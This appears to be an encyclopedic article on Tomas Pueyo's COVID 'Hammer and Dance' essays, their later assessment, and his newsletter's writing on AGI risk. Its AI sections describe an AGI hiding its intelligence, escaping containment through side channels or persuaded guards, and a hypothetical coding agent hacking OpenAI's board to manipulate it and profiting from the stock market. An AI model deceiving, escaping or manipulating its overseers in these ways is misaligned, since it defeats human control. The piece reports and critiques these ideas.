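It also doesn't excuse the confidence of the original essay, in which Pueyo presented a short lockdown as almost certain to work. He applies the rule unevenly too. He now says that everyone knew in March 2020 that masks worked and that governments should have required them at once. But in his essay that month, he advised keeping proper masks for health workers until there were enough, though he thought any face covering was better than none.

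Studies since 2023 have reached different conclusions about how much lockdowns achieved. A 2023 Royal Society review found good evidence that packages of strict measures reduced transmission, especially when governments acted early, but it did not weigh the costs. The economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke estimated the same year that the average lockdown in spring 2020 reduced COVID-19 deaths by about 3% compared with milder policies like Sweden's, though other researchers have objected to their choice of studies. In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry cited modeling in which locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. It added that earlier, lighter restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

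These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Herby and his colleagues studied what legal orders add when frightened people already stay at home, while the inquiry examined how much harm a week's delay does when infections are doubling every few days. The evidence supports Pueyo's urgency more strongly than it supports his Hammer.

### Governments and researchers who used the phrase

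The clearest case of official use is German. On 22 March 2020, three days after the essay came out, the Interior Ministry received a strategy paper called *Wie wir COVID-19 unter Kontrolle bekommen* ("How we get COVID-19 under control"). It compares three scenarios:

| Scenario | Infections | Deaths | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 70% of the population | over 1 million | two months of hospital rationing |
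| Stretching | 20% of the population | about 220,000 | seven months |
| "Hammer and Dance" | about 1 million people | about 12,000 | two months |

*Wie wir COVID-19 unter Kontrolle bekommen* used the English name, which almost certainly came from Pueyo, and called this the scenario that experts around the world were discussing most. It called for a sharp but short lockdown until testing could take over. In its timetable, R fell from 2.2 before 16 March to 0.5 by mid-April, as laboratories reached 100,000 tests a day. Germany had about 9,000 deaths by the end of June, so the forecast for the first wave was good, but the epidemic came back that autumn.

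The interior ministry's paper doesn't show that Germany adopted Pueyo's plan. A year later, opposition members of parliament asked about the paper, which had become notorious for advising officials to shock the public with descriptions of people suffocating at home. The federal government (Bundesregierung) replied in *Internes Corona-Papier des Bundesministeriums des Innern, für Bau und Heimat* (2021) that outside scientists had written it, unpaid, at the ministry's suggestion. The government added that this was one of many discussion papers, and that it had never approved the paper or put it into effect. Schools had also closed before the paper existed. The German case shows that Pueyo's vocabulary reached a ministry within days, but it doesn't support his much larger claim that several governments acted on his articles the day they received them.

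The economists Collard, Hellwig and colleagues (2020), in *The Hammer and the Dance*, combined an epidemic model with an economic model and named its two phases after Pueyo's. In the Dance of their basic model, however, the disease spreads slowly until the population reaches herd immunity, the outcome Pueyo wanted to avoid. They also found that a Hammer occurs without any government order, because people protect themselves. Assenza, Collard and colleagues (2020), in a summary also titled *The hammer and the dance*, put the length of the Hammer at 15 weeks. In their model, consumption fell by 20% when people acted on their own and by 24% under the best policy. If these figures are even roughly right, most of the economic damage came from the epidemic itself, which supports Pueyo's argument about cost. But much of the protection came from voluntary caution, which doesn't support the case for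 strict orders.

*Hammer und Tanz* (Lutz and Wolter, 2020), a note on the timing of the pandemic's economic effects, takes its title from the German version of the phrase. The phrase is still in use. In *Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control* (2026), an algorithm that balances deaths against economic losses imposes a strict lockdown for about 45 days and then reopens step by step. The algorithm was not programmed to follow a "Hammer-and-Dance policy", but the simulated population was being vaccinated from the first day, an advantage that no government had in March 2020.

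### The later essays

Pueyo spent the rest of 2020 explaining the Dance in more detail. "Out of Many, One", from the beginning of April, argued that the 50 U.S. states could not fight the virus separately while they competed for the same equipment and people traveled freely between them. Later that month, "Learning How to Dance" began a series in which he compared what the most successful countries had done, then covered masks, hygiene, testing and contact tracing in turn.

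In June he argued that other countries should not aim for herd immunity like Sweden. At that point Sweden had roughly ten times as many COVID-19 deaths per person as Norway and was still far from herd immunity. The comparison looks less one-sided now because, by several calculations, Sweden's excess mortality (deaths from all causes above the normal number) for 2020 to 2022 was among the lowest in Europe. Its first year was still clearly worse than its neighbors'.

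"The Fence", which he made with the *New York Times* in September, argued that a country that has suppressed the virus will catch it again from travelers unless it tests or quarantines them. Pueyo later softened this view. According to the best-known research in early 2020, closing borders only delayed an epidemic by a few days, so he came to think that governments could reasonably have either closed their borders or kept them open.

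In "The Swiss Cheese Strategy", from November, he used the psychologist James Reason's image of safety measures as slices of cheese, each with holes that the next slice covers. His slices included border controls, smaller social circles, masks and fresh air, and testing and tracing. If R starts at 2.5 and each of four measures prevents a quarter of the infections that get past the others, R falls to 2.5 × 0.75⁴, or about 0.8, which is low enough for the epidemic to shrink. In practice the measures overlap, since a mask adds nothing for somebody who is already staying at home. A country would therefore need more measures, or better ones, than this calculation suggests.

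## The Uncharted Territories newsletter and its writing on AI

### Launch and readers

Pueyo's COVID essays brought him tens of thousands of email subscribers. In early 2021, Substack, which hosts newsletters and takes a cut of what readers pay, offered him its support, and he launched Uncharted Territories there in May. In the launch post, he called COVID an urgent problem but not the most important one. He wrote that he had been thinking about other problems for years but had never found the "time, reason, or guts" to put them first. He said he was now going "all in", but two months later he was also working for Ankorstore.

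Everyone on the COVID mailing list received the free posts automatically. In most weeks, Pueyo planned to write one free article and one for paying subscribers on the same theme, with the paid one going deeper or trying out more radical ideas. In 2021, he also offered paying readers the chance to vote on topics, join monthly conversations and help him launch "a social currency or an NFT". About 200 of his 500 unpublished pages were drafts of blog posts.

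In June 2026, Pueyo's sign-up page listed over 111,000 subscribers. That total probably includes people who read only the free posts, so it is a poor guide to his income.

### Subjects and predictions

The site has sections called GeoHistory, AI, Energy & Climate, Society, Sex and Space, plus one for articles that don't fit elsewhere. Pueyo says he works on about 50 articles at once. He has written on why so many Indonesians live on Java, how elevators limit the density of cities and what the Vikings have to do with incels. In early 2026 he wrote about fertility, the future of oil states, robotaxis and how to found new cities.

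"Climate Caused the US Civil War", from August 2025, is typical of GeoHistory. Personal Learnings' *Uncharted Territories*, one reader's notes on 59 of the newsletter's articles, gives it the top rating. The article argues that climate determined which crops grew where, and therefore how much labor farms needed. Grain, the main crop of the cooler North, needs many workers for only a few weeks a year, so it paid farmers to hire them. Cotton and tobacco need work for most of the year, which made slavery profitable. The North and South developed different economies with opposed interests, and eventually fought.

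Law and politics explain a good part of what the argument attributes to crops. Climate surely mattered, since cotton isn't grown in Vermont, but it doesn't explain where the border ran. Kentucky and southern Ohio have much the same weather, and the Ohio River divided slave from free territory because Congress had banned slavery north of it in 1787. Enslaved people in Virginia grew a great deal of wheat. As late as 1824, Illinois voters had to defeat a campaign to legalize slavery.

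In the launch post, Pueyo listed what he believed about the future:

- Nation-states will "drift into irrelevance", and geography will matter less and less.
- Remote work will do to office workers what offshoring and automation did to factory workers.
- Bitcoin will replace gold, and cryptocurrencies will replace national currencies.
- AI will make life "unrecognizably better" but push many people into poverty.
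- Some people alive today will live forever.

None of these predictions has a date, so none can be proven wrong. He took a much greater risk with his COVID essays, which anyone could check within months. The prediction about nation-states also seems at odds with those essays, in which he had asked national governments to close borders and shut down economies. He argues that earlier communications technology created nation-states and that the internet and blockchains will undo them. The list was still on the site in August 2026, almost word for word. He had dropped only one belief, that global warming is "a social organization issue".

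### "OpenAI and the Biggest Threat in the History of Humanity"

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, Pueyo published *OpenAI and the Biggest Threat in the History of Humanity* (2023), in which he argued that the board had probably acted out of concern for safety. He spent most of the article explaining why people should be concerned.

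His argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that can do nearly anything a human can. Since that includes computer engineering, an AGI could improve its own design. It would not sleep, and it could run 50 copies of itself that exchange data thousands of times faster than people talk. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next one. Researchers call this rapid self-improvement an intelligence explosion, and Pueyo also uses the slang term "FOOM".

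This kind of explosion is faster than exponential growth because the doubling time shrinks. Suppose an AI takes 12 months to double its ability, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Any number of doublings then fits within 24 months (12 + 6 + 3 + …). But if each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, because the easy improvements come first, five doublings take more than seven years. The AI improves itself in both cases. The disagreement is about whether AI gets better at finding improvements faster than the remaining ones get harder to find.

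Pueyo's two examples were DeepMind's AlphaZero, which overtook all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself, and another DeepMind system that found a faster way to multiply matrices. These show that machines can pass people quickly where a computer can check the result. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can grade millions of its own games. It was much less obvious in 2023 that AI research would work like that. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected nearly two years between weak AGI and superintelligence. Pueyo feared that superintelligence would follow within hours, days or weeks, or months "if we're lucky", once an AI could improve itself as well as humans can.

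The next part is about alignment, or making an AI system pursue the aims people intend for it. Pueyo gave two reasons why nobody knows how to do this. People don't agree on what they want, and a machine that can rewrite itself might rewrite its goals. He then used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips. This AI would do better without humans, who might switch it off and whose atoms it could use. Almost any goal leads to the same intermediate aims of gathering resources and preventing interference, an idea called instrumental convergence. An AGI would also have reason to hide its intelligence until nobody could stop it.

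Pueyo didn't think people could lock such a system away either. Malware can already send data through the vibrations of a computer's fan, so he imagined a room with no cables or air, and with a metal cage to block signals. Someone would still have to go in to use the machine, and in experiments where one person played the AI and another the guard, some guards had let the AI out. People would also have to succeed on the first attempt, because they couldn't try again once a superintelligence had escaped.

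Pueyo thought AGI had a 70% to 80% chance of being good for humanity and a 20% to 30% chance of destroying it. He wrote that even a 1% chance of destruction would be a reason to slow down. He called climate change "dire, but not existential" and described the risk from AGI as "the biggest problem humanity has ever faced".

Pueyo made the danger concrete with a story in which a coding agent inside OpenAI hacks the directors' computers to convince them that Altman is lying. It makes its first millions by betting against Microsoft's shares, then follows Altman to Microsoft for the computing power. Pueyo added, "This is not what happened. Probably." A writer at the technology site BGR, in *The scariest thing I read about OpenAI’s Altman fiasco* (2023), said the scenario had changed his mind about such dangers, "if only slightly". The story is an effective illustration, but Pueyo had no evidence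 for hinting that it might be true.

### A reader's objection

One reader who objected in the comments had earned a doctorate in AI in 1979, co-founded four Silicon Valley companies and taught a Stanford course on the social effects of AI. He admired Pueyo's analysis of automation enough to assign it to his students. But he thought this article piled one hypothetical on another, and that Pueyo could have made an equally good case for aliens landing. He saw AI as automation, a tool with no aims of its own. He expected self-improvement to level off, and he thought that building a system able to wipe out humanity would take an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and that everyone would see it coming.

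Pueyo replied that OpenAI and DeepMind were projects on that scale. He argued that an AI could be dangerous without inventing its own goals, because its designers give it one and may get it slightly wrong. He added that human brains look like ape brains with more of the same structure, so more computing power might improve machines as growth improved brains. Reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had persuaded him most. Pueyo had come up with dozens of objections and found that Yudkowsky had already answered each one. Based on logic alone, he thought disaster was very likely, but he lowered the odds to about 20% because of how earlier fears had turned out, and out of hope.

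The reader had a point about piled-up hypotheticals, but it does little to weaken Pueyo's argument. Pueyo's summary makes four claims: an AGI could become very intelligent very fast, nobody could contain it, it would want to neutralize humans, and nobody knows how to align it. If each claim is 70% likely and they are independent, the probability that all four are true is 24%, which is about the risk Pueyo gave. For that probability to fall below 1%, each claim would have to be less than about 32% likely.

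Pueyo believed the argument because he couldn't find a flaw that Yudkowsky hadn't answered, which is a weaker reason than the argument itself. Yudkowsky had spent two decades preparing answers, so a newcomer could be expected to fail whether or not Yudkowsky was right. Pueyo was more careful with a second reader, who said there was no hard evidence that AGI was close. He agreed that people who expect AGI soon have to show why, but held that people who call it safe have to prove that too.

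### Why the board fired Altman

Altman was back in charge within a week. In a follow-up on 23 November, *The Singularity Is Fear*, Pueyo (2023) wrote that several clues suggested he had been right to connect the firing to fear that OpenAI was approaching AGI unprepared. He had called this a guess in the first article.

Pueyo had two main pieces of evidence. The first was a Reuters report that staff researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a discovery, a model called Q* that could solve some grade-school mathematics. Reuters's sources called the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances. The second was a thread by Nathan Labenz, who had tested GPT-4 before its release and found an early version "totally amoral". Labenz had taken his worries to a board member who had seen only a demonstration of the model. But that was about a year before the firing, and in the same thread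 Labenz praised OpenAI's later safety work and said he would trust Altman "more than most" to make the right decisions.

As Local News Matters noted, the board said it fired Altman because he had not been candid with it, and a rift over safety was speculation. Later accounts mostly support the board's explanation. The Washington Post reported in December 2023 that senior leaders had complained to the board about how Altman treated employees. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, said in May 2024 that he had withheld information from the board for years, including about the company's safety processes.

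Pueyo was wrong about the trigger, as far as anyone can tell, but partly right about the background. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the company's charter gave Toner the power to halt its work on AGI. A director with that job must be able to trust what the chief executive tells her, so even a dispute about honesty was related to safety. Q* was also a real project. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry, and it led to o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers.

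### "The Most Important Time in History Is Now"

o1 and its successor o3 prompted the next big essay, in January 2025. Pueyo, in *The Most Important Time in History Is Now*, wrote that AI could be more intelligent than humans in one to five years and "intelligent like gods soon after". Forecasters expected weak AGI by the end of 2026 and superintelligence by the end of 2029. He gave even more weight to the heads of the leading AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected powerful AI in 2026 or 2027, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind thought AGI was three to five years away. Pueyo found Hassabis especially convincing because Google's money meant he had no need to impress investors.

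Pueyo also cited test scores as evidence. On a set of hard science questions, o3 got 88% right, while people with doctorates got about 81% in their own specialty. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult unpublished problems, o3 got 25%, and no earlier model had passed 2%. Pueyo concluded that o3 was "better than experts in their own fields", but the scores alone don't show this, because answering set questions is only a small part of a scientist's job.

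Most of the essay's original reasoning is about what might stop this progress. Pueyo listed data, computing power, electricity, money and the quality of algorithms, and thought none of them would stop it.

Pueyo admitted that AI companies had used nearly all the text on the internet and that everything still undigitized might only double it. He proposed synthetic data as a solution. In many scientific fields, companies can have an AI produce exercises, check its answers automatically and train it on the results. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games and won 100 games to 0 against an earlier version that had studied millions of human moves. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just used a similar method for its R1 model, which cost about 25 times less to use than o1. Pueyo added that human brains learn from far less text than the internet contains, so better algorithms must exist.

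He estimated that American data centers would need about 200 terawatt-hours more electricity a year by 2028, and wrote that solar and wind were adding that much every year. The actual increase from solar and wind in 2024 was closer to 100. A few years of growth at that rate would still cover the need if other users didn't take the added electricity and the grid could deliver it. He expected computing power to be the tightest limit, but thought that rivals to the chip company Nvidia and cheaper models like DeepSeek's would ease it.

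Pueyo was too quick to dismiss a limit in the technology. He quoted a DeepMind researcher's statement that transformers, the type of network behind these models, "can solve any problem" if allowed to write out enough intermediate steps. The theorem behind that statement concerns what such a network could compute with the right settings. Training still has to find those settings, and the number of steps needed may be far too large to be practical.

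The answer about data has held up best. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI's progress in areas where computers can verify the answer helped change his mind about AI research. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has recorded Pueyo's essay for its podcast.

### The articles of 2026

Pueyo began 2026 with a paid article, *AI in 2026* (Pueyo, 2026), which covered who might win the AI bubble, how far AI had come in improving itself, the emergence of consciousness and the effect on jobs. He promised to write next about whether people can align AIs "or will they kill us all". In February he argued that data centers in space would become competitive because engineers could manage the radiation, the cooling and the cost of launching them. In *How I Use AI* (Pueyo, 2026), published in November, he calls ChatGPT his main research partner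 and says he pays $200 a month for it and has a dozen conversations with it a day. He tells disappointed readers to check which level of "thinking" they have selected.

On 4 December he went back to the largest scale. Pueyo (2026), in *The Dawn of Magic*, treats computing as the nearest thing to the magic he wanted as a child, and places it in a series of growth eras taken from the economist Robin Hanson. In each era something doubles at a steady pace until a much faster kind of growth takes over. The last column below follows from his figures:

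| What doubled | Doubling time | Length of the era | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of DNA | 400 million years | 4 billion years | 10 |
| Size of brains | 35 million years | 500 million years | 14 |
| Number of hominids | 250,000 years | 2 million years | 8 |
| Number of farmers | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 10 |
| Size of the economy | 20 years | 200 years | 10 |
| Computing with transistors | 2 years | 80 years | 40 |

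The acceleration is striking, but each row measures a different quantity. The last row fits worst, because earlier eras ended after eight to 14 doublings and transistors have had about 40. Either the next era is long overdue, or transistor counts are not comparable to counts of people or output. The second seems more likely, because an economy that had doubled every two years since the 1950s would now be billions of times larger.

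If AI does begin a new era in Hanson's sense, economic growth has to speed up. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are "extremely bullish" on what AI will be able to do, yet consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4% to 5% is more reasonable. At that pace an economy doubles every 14 to 18 years, hardly faster than in Pueyo's industrial era. Hanson is also hard to cite in support of fears about FOOM, because he argued against Yudkowsky for years that growth would speed up across the whole economy and that no single AI would leave everyone else behind.

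### Earlier dates and fewer warnings

Pueyo's estimates of when AGI would arrive, which he mostly took from forecasters, got earlier each time he wrote about it. In November 2023 he gave a range of 2032 to 2040. By mid-2024 he gave 2032, and in January 2025 his own range was 2026 to 2030.

The experts later moved the same way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the forecasts of the previous 18 months and found that progress had been faster than nearly all of them predicted. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have produced good forecasts. Pueyo's decision to listen to them looked naive at the time because they had products to sell, but it has turned out to be a good one.

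His date for superintelligence, the end of 2029, is now close to the middle of the debate. In early 2026, Patel still expected to wait most of a decade, but now expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, also reports that some experts think it could come in 2027. The economist John Quiggin disagrees, and in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always 20 years away. Pueyo's 2023 article predicted self-improving AI in about three years. That forecast has held up better than most, and by November 2026 Patel could point to plenty of evidence that AI was speeding up AI research.

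Pueyo's current level of worry is harder to judge. In 2023 he wrote that waiting decades for AGI would be worth it if the alternative might be extinction. In January 2025 he compared humanity to someone jumping off a cliff, "whether we want to or not", and left the question of a parachute for later articles. His 2026 articles are more often about companies, jobs and tools. He no longer leads with the risk, but he may think it is as high as ever, since he doesn't withdraw his 20% to 30% estimate in these articles.

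Some specialists have moved in the other direction. In the January 2025 essay, Pueyo quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as saying he would raise his odds of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50% if an AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' models reached that standard in July 2025. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within six to 12 months and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.
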